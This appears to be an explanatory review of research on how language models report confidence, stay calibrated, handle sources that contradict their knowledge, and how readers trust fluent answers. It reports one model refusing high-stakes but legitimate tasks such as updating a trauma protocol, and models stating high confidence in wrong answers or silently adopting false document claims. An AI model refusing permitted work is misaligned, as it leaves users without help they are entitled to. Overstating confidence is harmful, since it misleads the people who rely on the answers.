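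Later work suggests that the effects of reasoning and of the bias both vary. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models under pressure to change their answers. Giving in lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points, and reasoning models drifted towards agreement as much as others did. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), the bias of GPT-4o and Llama 3 depended heavily on the kind of text they were judging, and also on which psychological theory of lying the prompt supplied. When the theory was that people assume honesty by default, the models generally called more messages truthful, whether or not they were.

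## Whether stated and sampled probabilities match the truth

A reader who can't check an answer wants to know how likely it is to be right. In the bridge example, a model that answers "1931" should give that answer a probability of 80%. Researchers can get a probability from a model in several ways, and the results often differ.

### Three ways to read a probability

The most direct way to find the probability a model gives an answer is to look at its token probabilities. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability of "B" is the probability it gives to that option. This works poorly for longer answers, because the token probabilities multiply. A 286-token answer has a probability of only about 6% even if every token has a probability of 99%, and 286 tokens was the shortest average length for any of the test sets used by Müller, Popovič and colleagues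 (2026) in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. Companies also tend to withhold token probabilities. None of the 19 model services tested by Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* returned usable ones.

Another way to measure a model's probability for an answer is to ask the same question many times and count how often that answer comes up. Software first groups the answers by meaning, so that "1931" and "The bridge opened in 1931" count as the same answer. If 40 of 50 answers give 1931 and 10 give 1932, the model's sampled probability for 1931 is 80%.

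This method builds on semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024. Semantic entropy also groups sampled answers by meaning, but it measures how widely they are spread:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is each group's share of the answers. It is 0 bits if all the answers agree, 0.72 bits if they split 40 to 10, and 1 bit if they split evenly between two dates. High entropy is a warning that the model may be inventing its answer. However, nobody can check whether answers with an entropy of 0.72 bits are right "0.72 bits of the time", whereas the share of the largest group can be compared directly with accuracy.

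The last way is to ask the model for its confidence. This works with any model and needs only one answer. But the number is also generated text, and a model may produce "95%" because people often write such numbers after an answer.

### Two measures of calibration

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five of its answers and gets four of them right. It states 60% confidence in the other five and gets two right.

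Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence. It takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = 5/10 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 5/10 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

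Brier score = (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.225

Lower is better for both.

Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers but states 60% every time. Six of the ten are right, so its ECE is a perfect 0, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. The first model's numbers were too high, but a reader who kept only its 90% answers would have had four right out of five. The Brier score reflects this difference: the second model scores 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's 0.225. If the first model had stated 80% and 40%, it would have had an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.20.

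The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the model states p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is zero only if the model states the true probability. The second part depends on how uncertain the answer is, so a model that knows more can get a better score. Someone who picks at random from four options and states 25% confidence scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 on average.

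A low ECE can therefore be misleading. In Ibrahim and Zaki's experiment, one small model had a median ECE of 0.128, better than the 0.157 of a much more accurate commercial system, but its confidence had almost no value for ranking its answers. Müller and colleagues warn that when a model's confidence hardly varies, ECE mostly measures whether that confidence happens to be close to the model's average accuracy.

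### Why base models are calibrated on meanings

Pretraining adjusts the probabilities of tokens without reference to what an answer means. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) nevertheless found that base models are usually calibrated on meanings, and they offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

If 70% of a base model's sampled answers agree on each of a set of questions, but the majority answer is right only 60% of the time, the model could predict better by lowering the total probability of all wordings of that answer from 70% to 60% and raising the other answers in proportion. This would reduce the model's prediction loss by an average of about 0.03 bits per question, and pretraining rewards even small improvements like this. Kalai and colleagues made a similar argument for why base models have a small δ. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model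 is perfectly calibrated on grouped answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve its predictions.

A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't adjust the probability of a whole answer at once. An answer of 1931 might start with "1931" or with "The bridge opened in". To make 1931 less likely overall, the model has to change the probabilities from the first token onwards, before the wording is settled. It can do this if it can already predict from the question how often it would end up with each answer, even if it can't identify the right one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network is then enough to make the adjustment. They assume that pretraining finds improvements this easy to learn, which has some theoretical support but no full proof.

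They tested the explanation on models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of trivia and other factual questions. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied with a single word or a full sentence. Size made little difference to calibration, since models with fewer than a billion parameters got more questions wrong but their answers also agreed less often, which lowered their measured confidence.

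To test the proposed mechanism more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for each of several Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Models whose add-ons did this well were also better calibrated. The test doesn't require an answer key, so it could indicate whether to trust agreement among a model's sampled answers on questions nobody has answered yet.

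This kind of calibration holds only on average over many questions. A base model that had learned the misprinted date for the bridge might answer "1932" in all 50 samples and still be calibrated, if nearly all its other unanimous answers were right. The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training text, and few web pages consist of three contradictory documents followed by a question about them.

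### What post-training and reasoning change

Post-training rewards a model more for always giving the most probable answer than for varying its answers, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example. Suppose the probability that the bridge opened in 1931 is 80%, there is only one other possible year, and each right answer scores one point. Always answering "1931" scores 0.8 points on average, while answering "1931" 80% of the time and the other year 20% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. With the higher-scoring strategy, "1931" appears in 100% of the samples, which no longer matches its 80% probability.

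Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a version then trained on pairs of responses to favour the preferred one. The third was much worse calibrated than the other two. The explanation predicts this, because fine-tuning on examples, like pretraining, rewards a model for predicting text, while training on preferences does not.

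When a model reasons step by step, it usually can't tell what answer it will reach until it has done the working, so it can't adjust the probability of that answer in advance. Base models that reasoned through school maths problems were underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 contain various slips, the model's confidence in its most common answer is only 60%, even though that answer is right. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on school maths, but overconfident on competition problems.

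Müller and colleagues report better results for reasoning. They collected 685,000 responses to science and maths questions from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, sampling ten responses to each prompt. In both instruction-tuned and reasoning models, answers that recurred more often were more likely to be right, even when each response contained thousands of tokens of reasoning. They conclude that models remain calibrated over the meanings of their answers even after long reasoning.

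Part of the disagreement with Nakkiran and colleagues may come from how each group measured calibration. Müller and colleagues describe their calibration curves as well aligned, but their main summary is a correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. If answers with 60%, 80% and 100% agreement among samples were right 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, the correlation would be perfect even though confidence was 20 points too high in every bin. Agreement can therefore show which answers are more likely to be right without giving the correct probability for each.

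The other readouts did much worse in the same experiments. After instruction tuning, most models, except the Mistral models, put nearly all the token probability on one multiple-choice option, whether or not it was right. If a model gives almost 100% to every answer it picks, later correction can't identify which answers were doubtful. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one option early and had the same problem. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options in their reasoning, and their final probabilities remained more informative. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the companies don't publish enough detail to check.

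Stated confidence was almost always high and did not correlate with accuracy in the instruction-tuned models. The gpt-oss models did somewhat better on the hardest questions.

### How confident the models say they are

Larger commercial models state their confidence more accurately, but results vary widely. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after publishing their plan in advance. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. They were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic puzzles from the law school admission test, and underconfident on easy science questions.

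Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. It appears whenever confidence changes too little with difficulty. For example, someone who always claims to be 80% confident will be overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one.

To vary the difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability. On average, the models stated a 34.2% chance of being within one year, but the actual chance was 9.6%. Across all the age questions, the reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others. Their guesses were only slightly better, so they differed mainly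 in how well they judged their chances.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Others asked for precise calculations or for a particular word in a well-known book. The last quarter were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

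The table gives some of the results. The fourth column, calculated from the accuracy, shows the Brier score each model would have received if it had stated its average accuracy every time.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating average accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
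| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro got more answers right, while Opus's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer knew less than either model but gained the most from stating confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done equally well if it had stated 69% confidence every time.

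ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for calibrated guessing. This sounds worse than it is. A guesser who is right 25% of the time and says so gets a better Brier score than a perfectly honest model that is right 69% of the time and can't tell which answers are wrong. Two of the five, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better than they would have by always stating their average accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse, because nearly all its confidence levels were either around 25% or above 80%, and many of the high ones were wrong.

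The mixture of questions also makes it fairly easy to score well, because a question about a kiosk in Madrid is obviously harder to answer than a calculation. The volunteer improved the Brier score from 0.208 to 0.105, but stating only the average accuracy for each type of question would have achieved roughly half of that improvement, with a score of about 0.157.

More recent models appear in Ibrahim and Zaki's experiment from September 2026. They asked 19 language models to label short texts and conversations, for example by emotion, politeness or political ideology, and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Over 15 tasks, three Claude models had the lowest median ECEs:

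- 0.066 for Opus 5
- 0.073 for Fable 5.1
- 0.075 for Sonnet 5.

The figure was 0.233 for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a typical task, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for 76% of the items and was right about 74% of those.

The models weren't tested under equal conditions, because the OpenAI and Gemini models ran with low reasoning effort. Each task had at most 500 items, and Opus 5's uncertainty range is 0.046 to 0.137. When Ibrahim and Zaki instead put an equal number of answers in each bin, Sonnet 5 fell slightly behind the commercial system with the 0.157 score, although Opus 5 stayed ahead. The labels treated as correct also came from human annotators, who often disagree about politeness or ideology.

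### Guessing when the answer is not known

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this. Its benchmark, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a "hallucination rate":

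hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all its answers. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%, so it declined or partially answered 96% of the questions it didn't get right.

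A model with a higher hallucination rate can give fewer wrong answers overall, because the rate is calculated only over the questions it didn't answer correctly. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. The other 9% are partial answers or questions it declined. Its hallucination rate is about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%, close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that answered only 30% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 20% would give 14 wrong answers per 100 questions, slightly more than Claude Fable 5.2.

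A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has one of the lowest rates on the benchmark, at 8%. The rate therefore measures caution, and readers also need the model's accuracy to judge whether it is useful.

The rate can change quickly between models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's previous model to 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, while accuracy rose modestly. Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October, so the 51% is not comparable with the later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

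### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring doesn't reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Developers can include the stated probability in the reward, for example by giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the squared error used in the Brier score. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns an average of −0.4 points if the model states 100% confidence, but 0.09 if it states 30%. In general, an answer with probability q of being right earns an average of q² points if the model states q, so the model maximizes its average score by choosing its most likely answer and stating the true probability.

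The point for a right answer is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

Ibrahim and Zaki tested models built around this idea. A decision model chooses from a list of options and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. TypeSafe sells one called Jev, which it trains with an unpublished method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. Independent developers made an open version from a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its reward is the outcome (1 if the chosen option is right, 0 if it is wrong) minus the probability the model gave that option. If the model gives 70% to options that are right 60% of the time, the average reward is −0.1, and training lowers the probability. If they are right 80% of the time, the average reward is +0.1, and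 training raises it. When the probability matches the accuracy, the average reward is zero, and training no longer pushes the probability up or down.

Ibrahim and Zaki compared this open model with the same base model before the training:

| Median over the annotation tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Label quality (macro-F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.278 | 0.361 |
| ECE | 0.144 | 0.128 |
| Average accuracy as less confident answers are added | 0.445 | 0.505 |

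The training improved the labels more clearly than it improved the calibration. The rise in the last row is weak evidence of better confidence estimates, because more correct answers alone would produce it.

Jev was better calibrated than 16 of the 19 language models, but it wasn't well calibrated on every subject. When rating the empathy in conversations, it was at least 90% confident on 78% of the items and was right on only 38% of those. Even so, its confidence was useful for deciding when to use a stronger model. When Ibrahim and Zaki kept the labels Jev gave with more than 80% confidence and sent the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the median accuracy was 67.4%. Gemini alone reached 67.8% at nearly twice the cost.

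Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that post-training at the leading companies increasingly rewards accurate self-assessment, which would explain the results for the three Claude models. They also suggest that more capable models may have less uncertainty to misjudge. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Confidence when the evidence is incomplete or hard to find

In most of these tests, the model answers questions without any documents that could settle them. When the prompt includes such documents, the model has to estimate how much they support its answer.

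Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested this with short stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. The model has to say whether it is in the blue box. The evidence leaves the answer open, but the small model Qwen3-4B often expressed certainty in such cases. The rate depended on how it had to answer:

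- 14% when it completed a sentence and could write "might be"
- 27% when it could say "I don't know"
- 80% when it gave a confidence score from 1 to 5.

The question may partly explain the last figure, since a model could reasonably give a 5 because it is certain that the answer is "it might be". But its scores also seem to have become fixed. Mazzaccara and colleagues found 20 features in the activations that promote uncertain wording. Amplifying them corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences and made the model say "I don't know" in 30 of 82 cases where it had wrongly committed to an answer, but changed only one of 241 overconfident scores. The model did not reason before answering in any of these tests, and reasoning might have helped.

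Luis Sánchez of the company Toryx tested larger models in a more realistic setting in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). Six models answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. They had either only the relevant documents or the full collection, where they had to find the evidence among unrelated files. With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98.5%, and 83% of its answers counted as right. With the full collection, it still stated at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.4%, and 81% of them counted as right. Fable 5 varied its confidence more. When it stated at least 90% confidence with the full collection, its confidence averaged 93.5%, and 89% of those answers were right.

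These figures call for caution because there were few questions, the paper has a single author, and the grading program sometimes rejected correct answers for their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Those grading errors make the models look more overconfident than they were. Under the original grading, the six models had stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their answers marked wrong in the full collection. That share fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading. Sánchez argues only that confident errors remained common under every version of the grading.

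The extra documents in that test made the evidence harder to find, but the test did not measure how confidence changes when sources contradict each other. A test based on the bridge example could measure this. With only the archive's report in the prompt, a model's stated confidence in 1931 should be 90%. Adding the two travel sites that give 1932 should lower it to 80%. A third version should add two unrelated pages instead, to check that any fall comes from the contradiction and not from the longer prompt. Shao and colleagues' experiment suggests that the best models could do the arithmetic if the prompt stated how reliable each source was. Without those figures, a model would have to estimate the reliabilities and account for its uncertainty about them in its stated confidence.

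## How fluent answers can hide a conflict between sources

After reading the county archive's page and the two travel sites, a model might write, "The bridge opened in 1931." It may have weighed the sources, missed the second date, or noted the disagreement in its reasoning but left it out of the answer. The reader can't tell which, because the sentence is the same in each case.

A fluent answer can hide weak sources in the same way. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a government-funded service that answered questions about the EU ahead of a national referendum. Experts reviewed answers that the service had based on web searches. The answers were fluent and on topic, but the experts objected to a source in over a third of them, nearly always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant.

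In 2023, *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* proposed that a model should detect a conflict, locate it and present both sides so that the user can choose between them. When told to give one answer from a passage and another from its own knowledge, GPT-3.5 got both right only 3.1% of the time, though a prompt written for the task raised this to 56.9%. Those prompts asked for both answers, but most users don't know there is a conflict to ask about, so it also matters whether a model mentions the conflict unprompted.

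### Documents that contradict what models know

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, tested this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They started with 150 exam questions on health, psychology and economics, and kept those with a wrong answer that could pass for a genuine view. They then kept only the questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, which left 86. Most of the failures therefore can't be due to a model being unable to answer the question.

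For each question, a language model wrote a passage defending the wrong answer, and a second model rewrote it as a casual social media post, an encyclopedia-style article and a formal paper. One question is about a man with a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins and no audible heart sounds. Doctors should drain the fluid from around his heart (pericardiocentesis), but the documents recommend draining the space around his lungs (thoracentesis).

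The researchers attached each document to a request for help with either expanding personal study notes (low stakes) or updating an emergency department's trauma protocol (high stakes). In both cases, the user did not ask the model to check the document. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each response carried out the task, flagged the conflict and corrected the false claim.

### Silent and flagged adoption

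Luo and colleagues also ran a simpler multiple-choice test using only the encyclopedia-style articles and two older collections of conflicts. The models wrote a justification of two to four sentences and then chose an answer. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses flagged it. The models usually followed the document, except in FaithEval, a collection whose documents make obviously false claims. The psychology articles misled the models most often, and responses to them flagged the conflict least often.

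In silent adoption, a model follows the document and doesn't mention the conflict. In the stab wound case, it would recommend thoracentesis. In flagged adoption, it might add that doctors normally drain the fluid around the heart, but still choose thoracentesis because the article recommends it. Both answers are wrong, but the flagged one gives the reader a reason to check. Silent adoption was more common, and flagged adoption was most visible in Gemini and Qwen.

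A model that doesn't mention a conflict in its answer may still have noticed it, although Luo and colleagues describe this silent adoption as a failure to register the conflict. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek flagged the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in their justifications. Chat interfaces often hide the reasoning, so many users would never see those flags. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged far more conflicts in its justifications than in its reasoning, so a model may also have noticed a conflict that its reasoning doesn't mention. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often overall.

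All five models were much more likely to keep the correct answer when they flagged the conflict. This doesn't mean that flagging prevents errors, because a model that is already likely to keep its own answer has to explain why that answer differs from the document's, and the explanation counts as a flag.

### Correcting the document or refusing the task

In the realistic tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to do what the user asked and correct the false claim. Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models, and was less likely to flag a conflict when it complied. For the trauma protocol, GPT-5.4 would write the update with the right procedure and point out the error, while Sonnet 5 would decline.

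The two approaches are more similar than this suggests. Luo and colleagues read 74 refusals and found only nine with no output. Some of the others offered to draft a corrected version, and some already contained one.

Luo and colleagues argue that a model should comply less often and flag conflicts more often as the stakes rise. Only Sonnet and GPT-5.4 complied less often when the stakes were high, and no model's rate of flagging conflicts changed much. Their standard for compliance is debatable, because a corrected protocol may be more useful to a hospital than a refusal.

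The document's plausibility mattered more. The models flagged nearly all the documents that made scientifically impossible claims, but only about 25% of those rated as agreeing with established knowledge. The five models gave these ratings themselves, so a high rating may just mean that they missed the error. But in some cases a model rated a document as fully plausible and still raised the conflict when asked to use it.

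Every document in these conflicts was wrong, so a flag was always justified. The models raised far fewer flags when given correct documents, but they still raised some. In ordinary use, the document may be right and the model's stored knowledge out of date. A model that replaces the document's claim with its own would then introduce an error without warning the user.

### Scoring a report for hidden conflicts

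Luo and colleagues studied conflicts between a document and stored knowledge. *ConflictScore* measures how a report handles disagreements among its source documents. A language model splits the report into separate claims, then labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. There are two scores, and lower is better for both:

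count score = claims in conflict ÷ all claims

ratio score = average, over all claims, of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

Suppose a report says that the bridge crosses a river, has two lanes and opened in 1932. All three documents support the first two claims. The travel sites support the date, but the archive contradicts it. The documents conflict on one claim in three, so the count score is 0.33. The ratio score is (0 + 0 + 1/3) ÷ 3, or 0.11. The report would get a perfect score on older measures that only check whether some document supports each claim.

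If the report instead says that the bridge opened in 1931 or 1932, depending on the source, both scores fall to 0, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it.

However, the method can penalise a more informative report. If a report says that the archive gives 1931 and the travel sites give 1932, the software may treat these as two claims, each contradicted by the sources that give the other date. Two of the four claims are in conflict, and the scores rise to 0.50 and 0.25, worse than for the report that left out the disagreement. The method also does not account for how reliable each source is. A report that gave only the archive's date would have a ratio score of 0.22, twice that of the report that gave only the travel sites' date.

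The labels are fairly accurate. With Gemini 3.5 Flash doing the labelling, the method found 90% of the conflicts in a test set of 2,293 examples and wrongly reported a conflict in 2% of the examples without one.

The researchers then had three models write three-paragraph reports on 100 subjects, using web pages that disagreed about them. Some prompts said nothing about disagreement. Others asked the model to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts, or gave detailed rules for hedging and attributing claims. The table shows the average share of claims in conflict:

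| Model | No guidance | Brief guidance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

Asking for balance barely changed the scores, and the detailed rules made Qwen's worse. *ConflictScore* suggests that the splitting problem may be part of the reason, because a report that attributes each claim to a source contains more one-sided claims. So the table is weak evidence that the models ignored the instructions.

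Telling a model about the conflicts in its own answer had a clearer effect. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% when it received the conflict labels and answered again. A prompt that only encouraged the model to focus on the evidence raised accuracy to 86.8%. Among the questions with a detected conflict, the second attempt corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones.

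The labels show that the sources disagree, but not which one is right. In one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. When given the conflict labels, it changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents said that the act of chewing gum was illegal too.

### Assertive wording and the model's own certainty

When an answer doesn't mention a conflict between sources, its wording is a poor guide to how much to doubt it. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of models' wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still often have been wrong.

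The same experiment included questions that left out something essential, such as which person or place the user meant. The models attempted 471 of these without asking for clarification, but stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of those answers. In the rest, a user who meant a different person would have received an answer about the wrong one with no warning.

Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, compared how certain a model was with how assertive it sounded. GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true, explained each verdict and gave an uncertainty score. A second model, trained on human ratings, scored how assertive the explanations sounded. The correlation between certainty and assertiveness was only 0.3, where 1 would mean that assertiveness rose in step with certainty. Explanations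 often sounded assertive even when certainty was low.

They also asked 467 people to rate how assertive some explanations sounded. The correlation between these ratings and the model's certainty was only 0.145. But the sample included explanations that the researchers had rewritten to sound more or less assertive, which would weaken any natural link. The correlation of 0.3 is better evidence of how the model normally writes. However, it relies on uncertainty scores that the model wrote itself, which may not match the probabilities it computes.

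### How readers judge a fluent answer

Readers can't see a model's probabilities, so they have to judge an answer by its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. In their experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, then estimated the chance that each answer was right.

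When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they rated right answers as more likely to be correct than wrong ones only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the models' own probabilities, the figure was 75% to 78%. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models did worse than a user would normally expect.

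Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Matching the wording to the model's probability made people's estimates more accurate. However, the researchers selected responses whose wording already matched, so they didn't test a system that adjusts its wording as it answers. The models are also old, but the results about length and wording concern readers, who have changed less than the models have.

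An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a model's answers, some with explanations or links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

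People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, and the contradictions arose naturally, so those three may have differed in other ways too. Still, the finding suggests that when a model merges two conflicting documents into one consistent story, it removes a clue that would have made some readers suspicious.

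### Confidence labels and warnings about disagreement

An interface can also display the model's confidence next to the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, the largest experiment on such labels, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Half the answers were wrong. One recommended starting a blood pressure drug at 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots had a confidence label or percentage, and others had source icons. In one version, the medical answer ended with a warning that "not all the sources I checked agree on this information".

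On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77, and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. The confidence label therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was true. It had a similar effect on right and wrong answers, so it helps readers only if the model's confidence is accurate.

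People may also misunderstand a confidence label. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer.

The experiment doesn't show whether a warning leads people to check, because participants only rated a screenshot. *First Impressions* (2026) gives some evidence that a visible conflict can. When an AI summary of a product disagreed with the user reviews next to it, the odds that people found the information sufficient were about half as high.

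### The cost of too many warnings

If a model mentions every possible doubt, readers may learn to ignore its warnings. Suppose 10 of 100 answers involve a serious conflict between sources. If the model warns about nine of those and 30 of the other 90, only nine of its 39 warnings point to a serious conflict.

Misplaced warnings can also make people reject correct answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted an AI partner's answers. When the researchers put hedges only on wrong answers, acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct answers hardly changed. But when the system decided where to hedge, 31% of its hedges were on correct answers, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. The changes in the second condition were not statistically significant, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

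The meaning of a hedge also depends on how often people use it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual people the start of an answer, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on it or look up the answer. The participants were more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, where hedges are common, than in English. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, but readers discounted the hedges, which cancelled out the benefit. In the languages tested, people relied on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time.

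One alternative is to separate the sources instead of hedging the whole response. *Don't Pick a Winner* describes a system that reports the document's claim and then adds the model's own answer, marked "as far as I know". With a Qwen model, that answer was right 79.9% of the time when it was worded confidently, 41.7% when it used words like "likely" and 28.3% when it expressed uncertainty. These hedges were informative, but 67% of the responses had none, and the model's own answer was right in 58.7% of those.

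For the bridge, a model could write, "The county archive gives 1931, which is probably right, but two travel sites give 1932." This is only slightly longer than the date alone, and the reader learns where to check. The warning that Warren and colleagues tested was much vaguer. It mentioned that some sources disagreed about the drug, but didn't name them or give the doses they recommended.

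## How public chatbots handle false claims on the live web

In the bridge example, the model is given the three documents. A public chatbot has to find its own on the web, where some pages are written to mislead, and its search can fail before the model reads anything.

### From a question to a cited answer

A search-based answer usually takes five steps. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries, and a search engine ranks the pages that match. Software selects passages from some of those pages and adds them to the model's context. The model then writes an answer from the passages and its stored knowledge, and links its claims to sources.

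In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. One question in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) was why Ukraine bombed the monastery. A search query that copies the user's wording is likely to match pages that make the same accusation. Asking who shelled the monastery would probably return more news reports.

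Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six commercial chatbots, found that they relied heavily on English-language sources even for questions about non-English news.
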